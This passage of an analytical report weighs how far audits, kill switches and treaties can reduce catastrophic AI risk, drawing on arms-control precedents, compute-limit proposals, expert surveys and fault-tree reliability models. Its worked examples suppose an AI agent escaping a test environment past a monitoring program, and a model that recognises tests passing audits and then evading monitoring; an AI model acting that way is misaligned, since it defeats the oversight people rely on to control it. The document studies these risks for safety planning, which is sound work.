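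| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Catastrophic | Two bombings known, nuclear war foreseen | Fairly well, and better since the 1990s | Nine nuclear states today |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Severe | Known | Well for stockpiles, poorly for small batches | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but Syria used sarin after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Severe to catastrophic | Mostly foreseen | Barely | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

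The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the layer. Governments signed a first treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the Vienna Convention didn't oblige anyone to cut emissions. Its members were too unsure of the right measures, so they committed to research instead. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later and limited trade with countries that stayed out.

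So states began to act against a harm before they had properly seen it, but they had unusual advantages. A small number of companies made the gases, and those companies could sell substitutes. Compliance was also easy to check. When factories, many of them apparently in eastern China, started making a banned gas again after 2012, scientists noticed by measuring the air, which they could do without anyone's permission.

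The NPT's record looks good compared with early forecasts. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first test.

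But Iraq came close to building a bomb. In 1991 coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 is enough for a bomb. Until then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly checked that countries weren't misusing declared sites. Afterwards the agency also began looking for undeclared sites, and it drew up a stronger inspection agreement that 133 countries had adopted by 2021. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But governments did learn from the near miss in Iraq, even though the harm at stake was catastrophic.

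Inspections also depend on states continuing to let inspectors in. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors away from the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. The nonproliferation treaty's 191 members ended their review conference in May 2026 without a joint document, the third failure in a row. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) described the divisions as unresolved in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*.

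The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site there. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. The inspectors oversaw the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. They could do much less about Syria, which joined in 2013, gave up the weapons it admitted to having, and then used sarin and chlorine.

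The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to found it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. The United States and Russia now accuse each other of breaking the convention, as Finke notes, and there is no inspectorate that could settle the matter.

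### Severity or verifiability?

How easily outsiders can check on members is a better guide to whether a weapons treaty works than how deadly the weapons are. Nuclear and biological weapons could both kill millions of people, yet the nuclear treaty has a fairly good record, while a founding member of the biological treaty cheated on an industrial scale. Chemical weapons are less deadly than either, and their treaty's record falls somewhere in between. Nuclear programs are easier to check because enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment as a vaccine maker.

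Four hand-picked cases can't prove this, because they differed in more than how easy the treaties were to check. For example, a chemical company gained less by cheating on the Montreal Protocol than the Soviet military thought it was gaining from anthrax. We also know only about the violations that were discovered. *Our WMD treaties are working* is more positive about these weapons treaties and judges them all effective, though some more than others. The biological convention may have deterred some governments from ever starting a programme, but nobody can count them.

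Hoffman and colleagues found that oversight and transparency don't make treaties more effective. This seems to conflict with the evidence that verification helps, since verification looks like a form of both. The two findings are consistent if catching a cheat matters only when someone then acts on it. The NPT has no penalties of its own, but CSIS argues that other governments used inspectors' reports to decide when to impose sanctions or use force. Enforcement would also depend on verification, because governments need to know who is cheating before they can respond.

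Whether a danger was new seems to have mattered least. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, long before companies sold made-to-order DNA by post. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* finds that the convention, together with a UN Security Council resolution, already gives a legal basis for making those companies screen their orders. States would only have to clarify this, although even that would be hard to agree on at present. The convention covers the new technique because it bans biological weapons whatever their origin or method of production, instead of listing known ones.

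### Limiting an input

Supporters of AI treaties have a good answer to the problem of failures no one has described yet, which is to limit the resources needed to build a dangerous system. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium without knowing a bomb's design or target. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would work the same way, and would apply whether the model turned out to deceive its makers or to fail in a way no one had foreseen.

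Finke gives an older precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage and gun calibre of warships that no one had yet designed. It restrained the great powers for over a decade, until Japan gave notice to leave. But it had the usual weakness of a numerical limit. Navies that couldn't build more battleships built cruisers up to the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed.

Suppose that 80% of the risk from unforeseen AI failures comes from models trained above some cap, and that a treaty limiting training inputs prevents 90% of that training. The treaty would remove 72% of the risk, even though nobody has described any of the failures. An audit whose standard covers a tenth of the same risk could remove at most 10%.

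The result of that sum depends mostly on the 80%, and nobody knows the real figure. An input limit helps only with dangers that need the input. It does nothing about models that already exist or small models that people combine or modify in harmful ways.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds that most use computing power as the input. Computing power tends to rise with a model's abilities, and it comes from physical chips that few companies can make. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The strictest proposed threshold for regulation is 10²¹ FLOP, and the most permissive is 10,000 times higher, at 10²⁵. Negotiators don't have to foresee how a model would fail, but they do have to guess how large a dangerous model would be, and the lack of precedent makes that harder.

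### What the AI proposals would do

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers keep building models above the threshold as long as the models passed inspection. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would examine each large model during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms audited the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China.

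This design loses much of the advantage of an input limit, because computing power determines only which models get inspected, and the pause still depends on an inspector finding something. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call AI model testing an immature science and say that no one can anticipate every way AI could do harm.

The proposal is also unclear on what happens when tests are inconclusive. It says institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the model *does* pose one, which puts the burden on the institute. The difference is small for a familiar danger with good tests. But when the danger is unprecedented, most test results probably won't show whether the risk is acceptable, so the treaty's value depends heavily on which rule applies.

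Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead propose a flat ban on large training runs. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing AI. The ban might last for decades. The limit is strict by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as the ban would allow.

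To enforce it, the coalition would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside a monitored site. At an optimistic 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to pass 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start. The chip limit is therefore a decent barrier to the largest runs but would do little to stop those between the two thresholds, for which the coalition would need other evidence.

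Scher and colleagues think one country acting alone would achieve little, because if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist. They also admit it would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian control, though they think the present course is worse on that last point.

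### How would the limits end?

Most proposals treat the limits as temporary, but few specify when to lift them. Finke examined eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets out conditions for deciding that its purpose is complete. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

It is hard to write such a condition for a danger that nobody has seen. Finke says that years without AI accidents would show only that the permitted systems were safe, and would be little evidence about the forbidden ones. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause accidents on purpose. A panel of experts could decide, but governments may not accept its judgement. Tests of a model's defences might help if they were demanding enough. Finke cites a system that held up fairly well through 3,000 hours of paid attacks, but that several members of the public then broke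 completely within five days.

Finke proposes postponing the question, somewhat as the Vienna Convention did, except that the restrictions would apply from the first day. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what progress on rogue AI, misuse and social disruption would justify raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

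A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. That is reasonable, but a member that has simply changed its mind could also use the clause to leave. The United States used a similar clause to leave a missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the NPT.

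Finke also cautiously assumes that members could not switch off one another's AI infrastructure and that fear for their reputation would be their main reason to comply. If Hoffman and colleagues are right about enforcement, reputation is a weak way to enforce a treaty. The technical off switch that MIRI wants governments to build would help, because members could then directly stop a member that cheats.

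### Catching a secret project

Inspections are more likely to catch a treaty member that cheats if its project takes longer. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret training project. A three-year project would then have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of being discovered before it finishes, while a one-year project would have a 30% chance.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed set of hidden chips can produce a dangerous model sooner. If the computing needed for such a model falls to a third of its previous level each year, a training run started a year from now would take a third as long on the same chips as one started today.

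| When the project starts | Time it needs | Discovered at 30% a year | Discovered at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the treaty begins | 3 years | 66% | 27% |
| One year later | 1 year | 30% | 10% |
| Two years later | 4 months | 11% | 3% |

The last column is there because cheats could also use the savings to run fewer chips, which draw less power and are harder to find. Either way, the most that inspections can achieve falls, even though the inspectors do their job as well as before. To keep a 66% chance of catching a one-year project, they would have to become more than twice as good at finding it.

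The calculation favors the inspectors by treating every year as a fresh chance. In practice, they may miss a site for a lasting reason, such as a government having hidden it well. If half of all secret projects are impossible to find and inspectors have a 60% chance each year of finding each of the others, the average chance in the first year is still 30%. But over three years they find only 47% of projects, not 66%. Governments also have to act on what the inspectors find. If they stop four out of five of the projects found, a 66% chance of finding a project becomes a 53% chance of stopping it.

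However, the calculation leaves out deterrence. A government with a lot to lose might not start a project that has even a 30% chance of exposure, and deterring such projects could be most of what a treaty achieves.

One way to slow the decline is for members to keep lowering the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise it as often as every couple of months. Under the table's assumption, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to hold abilities where they were. The ban would then cover ever smaller and more ordinary computing projects.

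Or they could restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. Their treaty would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and they point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But such a ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because an idea for a better algorithm fits in a notebook and looks much like ordinary computer science. A treaty on computing power would start out resembling the NPT. As algorithms improved, it would rely more on its research ban and have more of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention.

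### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind is under negotiation. The closest equivalent is talks between the United States and China. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November.

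Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AP describes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It isn't a treaty, since only one government took part.

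Neither arrangement, as announced, caps computing power or lets one country inspect another's data centres. The talks do involve the right two countries, and limiting them to two may help, since Hoffman and colleagues found signs that treaties work better when fewer states negotiate them. The incident channel might matter more than it seems to. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that governments will accept a treaty only after seeing concrete harm, and want incident reporting in place early so that the evidence reaches people who can act on it.

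## What do experts expect mitigation to achieve against the worst harms?

There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can check how well audits, kill switches or treaties work against one. Researchers have instead asked experts what they expect. The largest such study, a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, defines a "catastrophe" as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

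### Two versions of the next five years

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. All three rounds were completed by 79% of the panel. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Nearly half worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. The number with the expertise to rate a given risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

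For each risk, the experts spread their 100 points once under each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table gives the figures for seven leading risks. The last column shows the percentage by which mitigation reduces the chance of catastrophe, calculated with the effectiveness formula.

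| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

The first figure for environmental harm and the second figure for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. The fifth risk that stayed above 10% was inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

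"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. An AI-designed pathogen could count as both, so the rows can't be added together. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual runs from 17% to 26%, and the one for power centralisation from 12% to 25%. Rounding also matters, because the share removed would be 47% if the 12% for dangerous capabilities was really 11.5%, and 42% if it was really 12.5%.

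The averages also give more weight to the most worried experts. Suppose one expert expects mitigation to lower a 40% chance of harm to 20%, and another expects it to lower a 2% chance to 0.2%. These are cuts of 50% and 90%, which average 70%. But the average probability falls from 21% to 10.1%, a cut of only 52%. The table's figures are based on average probabilities, so a typical expert may have expected mitigation to remove a larger or smaller share of the risk than they suggest.

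### Do the answers fit the claim that mitigation weakens with severity?

The largest falls in percentage points were in risks that started high. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each fell by about 10 points, weapons and cyberattacks by 9, and misalignment by 8. This doesn't obviously fit the claim that mitigation works less well against worse harms.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations:

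- The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce.
- Work to reduce them may already be under way.
- A risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The second seems the weakest, because business as usual already includes existing practices, so it works only if experts credited current efforts to the other scenario. The third could account for most of the pattern. If every expert cut every risk by 45%, a 21.5% chance would fall by nearly 10 points and a 10% chance by only 4.5. In the table, the share of risk removed has no clear relationship to the starting probability.

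A higher chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a worse catastrophe, and every figure in the table is for the same severity level. To see whether mitigation works less well as severity rises, we have to compare levels within one risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an online chart, shows the two scenarios side by side for each level. The study's averages also give a rough answer.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average severity of a risk weights each level, numbered from 1 to 5, by its probability. That is the same as

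average severity = 1 + P(minor or worse) + P(substantial or worse) + P(severe or worse) + P(catastrophic)

For dangerous capabilities, the average under business as usual was 3.49, so the four probabilities add up to 249 percentage points. The chance of catastrophe is 21.5 of these points, and the other three probabilities total 227.5. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average for every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53, which is 36 to 53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by 9.5 points, so the total of the other three probabilities fell by between 26.5 and 43.5 points, or 12% to 19%.

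The experts expected mitigation to remove about 44% of the chance of catastrophe but less than a fifth of the combined chances of reaching the lower severity levels, which is, if anything, the reverse of the claim. The same calculation gives a similar result for power centralisation, competitive dynamics, false information, and weapons and cyberattacks.

One panellist's answer on discrimination shows how this can happen. Under business as usual, this expert put the chance of substantial harm at 70% and of severe harm at 30%. With mitigations such as bias audits and human oversight, the figures were 60% and 20%, leaving 20% for other, presumably milder, levels. The chance of severe harm fell by a third, while the chance of at least substantial harm fell by only a fifth.

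Much of this is arithmetic. Some harm is nearly certain, so the chance of at least minor harm can hardly fall. PPC Land quotes a panellist saying that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work at $50,000 each is enough for "substantial" harm. And when mitigation turns a catastrophe into a severe event, the chance of catastrophe goes down but the chance of severe-or-worse harm doesn't. The figures show that this panel, on average, didn't expect mitigation to become less effective at the top of the scale, but for these reasons they don't show that catastrophes are easier to prevent.

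### The top level is very wide

The claim could still be true within the catastrophic level, which covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction. Suppose the 21.5% chance of catastrophe consists of a 20.5% chance of losing $100 billion and a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion. The expected loss is then $120.5 billion ($20.5 billion + $100 billion). If mitigation cuts the chance of the smaller loss by 9.5 percentage points and leaves the larger one unchanged, the expected loss falls by $9.5 billion. The chance of a catastrophe falls by 44%, but the risk, measured as probability times severity, falls by only 8%.

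Nobody asked the experts to divide the top severity level, so we can't tell whether they had such a division in mind. Their comments suggest they were imagining quite different catastrophes. One expert on false information described a familiar harm adding up over time rather than an unprecedented disaster. This expert reasoned from the yearly cost of scams and doubted that any amount of spending could keep five years of losses below $100 billion.

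The study can't isolate the effect of novelty either. Data centres' energy use is familiar and easy to measure, yet in the experts' estimates, environmental harm had the smallest share removed by mitigation in the table, at 29%. The share was about 47% for misalignment, which has no historical record. This is weak evidence against the idea that familiar harms are easier to reduce, because it rests on only two risks and few experts rated environmental harm.

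The experts' reasons for the risks that stayed above 10% also had little to do with novelty. They wrote that inequality is deeply entrenched, that large models will keep using energy and that the companies building AI are best placed to profit from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models. The usual argument about novelty fits dangerous capabilities better. One expert called them hard to predict because they emerge as developers scale up AI systems.

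### What were the experts imagining?

Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence that named no measures. They kept it short because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would anchor people to a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

In the written comments on toxic content, one expert listed better filters, labels on synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and targeted enforcement. For privacy, another wanted limits on how long companies keep data and a default of not recording what users type. These are mostly engineering and business practices. One expert on weapons could have had a treaty in mind and another only a voluntary code, so the 43% for weapons and cyberattacks isn't an estimate of how well audits, kill switches or treaties would work.

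The scenario also assumes that organisations and governments make the effort, which may explain why competitive dynamics had the largest proportional reduction. A race is dangerous because nobody slows down to take precautions, so a scenario in which developers and governments all take sensible precautions already leaves out part of the danger. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition gives developers reasons not to act, so the real reduction could be much smaller than 58%.

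The fall between the scenarios was statistically significant for all 24 risks. This mostly shows that experts agreed on the direction, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone would expect a sensible effort to make things worse. It doesn't make the size of the fall more reliable.

### Good measures that may never happen

Two other surveys did name their measures, and they seem to contradict each other about audits.

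*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. The experts said how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The table shows their agreement in each area for incident reporting and the measures closest to audits and kill switches.

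| Measure | Lowest agreement in any area | Highest agreement in any area |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Outside audits before a model's release | 62% | 87% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests for dangerous abilities | 63% | 83% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt | 51% | 78% |

More than three in five experts thought outside audits would help, even in the area where confidence in audits was lowest. The halt had the weakest support of the four measures, with barely half of experts agreeing in the area where its support was lowest. The survey didn't include treaties because it was about measures for developers.

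These percentages show how many experts think a measure would effectively reduce a risk, but not by how much. If 87% agree that audits would do so, they might all expect a cut of 10%, or all expect 80%. The list also favoured measures that already had some support. Uuk and colleagues chose measures partly because they had a plausible link to lower risk, had worked in related settings or had been recommended by other experts, and then refined the list at a workshop. They also acknowledge that industry was under-represented, at about 8% of the sample.

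Most importantly, the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that developers would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Those assumptions exclude most of the problems that weakened audits in Gujarat and New York.

Experts surveyed by three RAND researchers were much more pessimistic. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of 24 American experts in January and February 2025. The panel judged 11 categories of law and policy that might lead developers to make a catastrophe less likely. It rated mandatory audits among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. It rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. The experts doubted most of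 the categories, and became more doubtful about their feasibility over the three rounds.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether an audit would reduce risk if everyone did their job, while Romanosky and colleagues asked whether a policy was feasible and desirable, which brings in politics, cost and side effects. "Feasible" also had different meanings in the two surveys. In the first, 98% of experts called outside audits technically feasible, meaning that someone could carry them out. The American panel in the second also had to consider whether a government would require them, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years.

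An expert could agree with both results. Suppose mandatory audits would remove 40% of a risk but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would remove 10% but has a 60% chance of wide adoption. The expected reduction is 4% for the audits and 6% for the standard. A politician choosing what to push for this year might prefer the standard, even though the audits would remove more of the risk if they became law.

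Events in the United States since early 2025 have partly matched the panel's forecast. States such as California have acted, and the White House accord of September 2026 promised outside auditors but did not make the promise enforceable. But 24 people from one country are a small sample, and an election or a serious accident could make their view of what is feasible outdated.

### Estimates for two named safeguards

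A 2025 study of biological risk, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to measuring effectiveness because it named both the harm and the safeguards. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would change that chance.

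The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. The researchers then asked the experts to assume two safeguards:

- **Controls on models.** Developers would have to keep the most advanced models on their own servers, and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.
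- **Controls on DNA orders.** Major economies would require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

With both in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. The safeguards' effectiveness is then

1 − 0.4/1.25 = 68%

Some of the remaining risk has nothing to do with AI. If we count only the risk that AI added, the safeguards remove 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points, or 89%.

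That is much more than the 43% for weapons and cyberattacks in the larger study. We can't compare the two directly, since 100,000 deaths is only "severe" on the Delphi scale and the larger study covers a much wider range of attacks. But the biology experts also had a specific obstacle to assess. An attacker who wants to build a virus from ordered genetic material has to get the order past the company that makes the material, so the experts could picture where the attack would fail, even though this harm hasn't happened yet.

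The estimate depends on the safeguards being in place everywhere that matters. Keeping future models on company servers does not restrict capable models that people have already downloaded, and screening by major economies leaves suppliers in other countries unscreened. The package would also require several governments to agree to act together.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with expert forecasts. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments until after 2030. When the researchers checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The median expert had said this ability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, so by their own reasoning the risk was already five times their starting estimate.

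People who were wrong about when AI would reach a given level can still be right about what safeguards would do at that level. But people who underestimate AI may also underestimate how well it could help an attacker get around the screening.

### What can't a survey tell us about a ceiling?

None of these studies had experts estimate the most that mitigation could achieve. The Delphi experts rated a pragmatic effort, so their figures are closer to a lower limit on what they think is possible. Someone who expects a pragmatic effort to remove 44% of a risk must believe the maximum is at least 44%, but could put it at 50% or 99%. Uuk and colleagues assumed good execution, which is closer to the maximum, but they asked experts whether they agreed that measures would reduce risk, not by how much.

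The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though an event had to kill 800 million people to count as one.

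If the experts exaggerated the risk, their estimates of its size would be affected more than their estimates of how well mitigation works. If they made both scenarios ten times too likely, the true risk from dangerous capabilities would fall from 2.15% to 1.2%, which is still a 44% reduction. But this holds only if they exaggerated by the same factor in both scenarios. An expert who was too pessimistic about the danger but realistic about the safeguards would also distort the percentage reduction.

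A larger panel narrows the confidence interval around the average opinion, but that opinion can still be wrong if everyone lacks the same evidence. Several rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings and expose bad arguments, but they can't supply the missing evidence. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement over severity was greatest for the most extreme outcomes.

Surveys are better at collecting reasons than at producing precise numbers. Other people can check a claim that an entrenched interest will make a risk persist, or that an attacker must get past a DNA supplier. They can also check forecasts that have a date and a clear condition, as when the virology test revealed a mistake within months.

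Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations are. To estimate the ceiling on a measure's effectiveness, researchers would have to ask experts about one measure at a time, have them assume flawless execution, and collect estimates for several sizes of harm, separating extinction from a $100 billion loss. The study could include a line for "anything else", but an expert who filled it in would be guessing how well a measure works against a danger they couldn't describe.

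## How do analysts calculate a ceiling for several safeguards together?

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge what mitigation would achieve overall. Safety engineers at chemical plants and nuclear reactors instead usually estimate how often each safeguard fails, then calculate how often all of them fail together. This can give a ceiling for the whole set, but the result depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

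### Fault trees, event trees and bowties

Most of these calculations start from one of two diagrams. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes both. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from something going wrong and works forwards through the ways it could turn out.

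Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI agent might escape from a test environment. In any year there is a 10% chance that someone sets the environment up wrongly, and a 5% chance that the agent finds an unknown flaw in the software. Either problem gives the agent a possible way out, so the fault tree joins them with an "or" and the developer adds the chances to get 15%. (If the two are independent, the exact figure is 14.5%, because the sum counts years with both problems twice.) The agent escapes only if a monitoring program also fails to block it, which happens 20% of the time. The fault tree joins that condition with an "and", so the developer multiplies 15% by 20% to get a 3% chance of escape per year.

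Analysts then use an event tree to trace what follows. Suppose staff notice an escape within the hour 70% of the time, and the shutdown works in 90% of those cases.

| After an escape | Chance, given an escape | Chance in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and the shutdown works | 63% | 1.9% |
| Staff notice but the shutdown fails | 7% | 0.2% |
| Nobody notices in time | 30% | 0.9% |

The last two rows add up to 1.1% a year. Without any safeguards the figure would be 15%, so the safeguards together remove about 93% of the risk, assuming every uncontained escape does the same damage.

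A bowtie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, which engineers call the top event. Threats fan out to the left and consequences to the right, and the safeguards, or barriers, are on the lines connecting them to the event. Audits and treaties mostly belong on the left, while a kill switch can go on either side, depending on whether it stops a system before or after people lose control of it.

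### Multiplying the barriers

Engineers rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it. If barriers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten together let through one case in a hundred, which makes them 99% effective. A third such barrier would raise that to 99.9%.

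If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied together, so adding more safeguards can bring the combined failure rate as close to zero as desired. Ten safeguards that each fail half the time would together let through only one case in 1,024. That figure is not credible for ten such safeguards at the same company, because the calculation assumes that they fail independently.

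A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several barriers at once, such as a power cut that disables both the fire alarm and the sprinkler pump. Many things could cause such a failure in AI safeguards. A developer that misleads its auditor may also control the kill switch. A model that recognises tests could pass an audit and then avoid detection by the monitoring program. The bottlenecks that Cappelen and colleagues describe can also be common causes if several safeguards share one.

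Nuclear engineers took this up early. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest model still in wide use is the beta-factor model, which splits each barrier's failures into those that happen independently and those that come from a shared cause. The shared fraction is called beta, or β. For *n* similar barriers that each fail with probability *p*,

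chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If the same two barriers each fail one time in ten, and 10% of their failures are common-cause, then common-cause failures disable both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Independent failures coincide another 0.81% of the time (0.09 × 0.09). Both barriers fail together about 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

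| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The right-hand column never falls below 1%, so the ceiling for any number of these barriers is 1 − βp, or 99%. The first three barriers provide most of the possible gain. Halving either β or each barrier's failure rate would raise the ceiling to 99.5%, while a sixth barrier of the same kind would add almost no protection.

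Common causes of failure matter more when the barriers are reliable. If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. With β at 10%, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000.

The formula can also overstate the risk. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every barrier, but some causes defeat only two out of three. For example, an inspector working for a foreign government might catch something that a developer's own auditor and monitoring program both missed. More detailed models allow for these partial failures. The 1% floor holds only if β measures causes that would defeat every barrier.

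### How large is beta in practice?

For a long time, oil and gas engineers relied mostly on expert judgement and figures borrowed from nuclear plants to estimate how often safeguards fail from a shared cause. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) read about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, discussed failures with the staff, and sorted the failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause.

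| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested from the field data |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency and process shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

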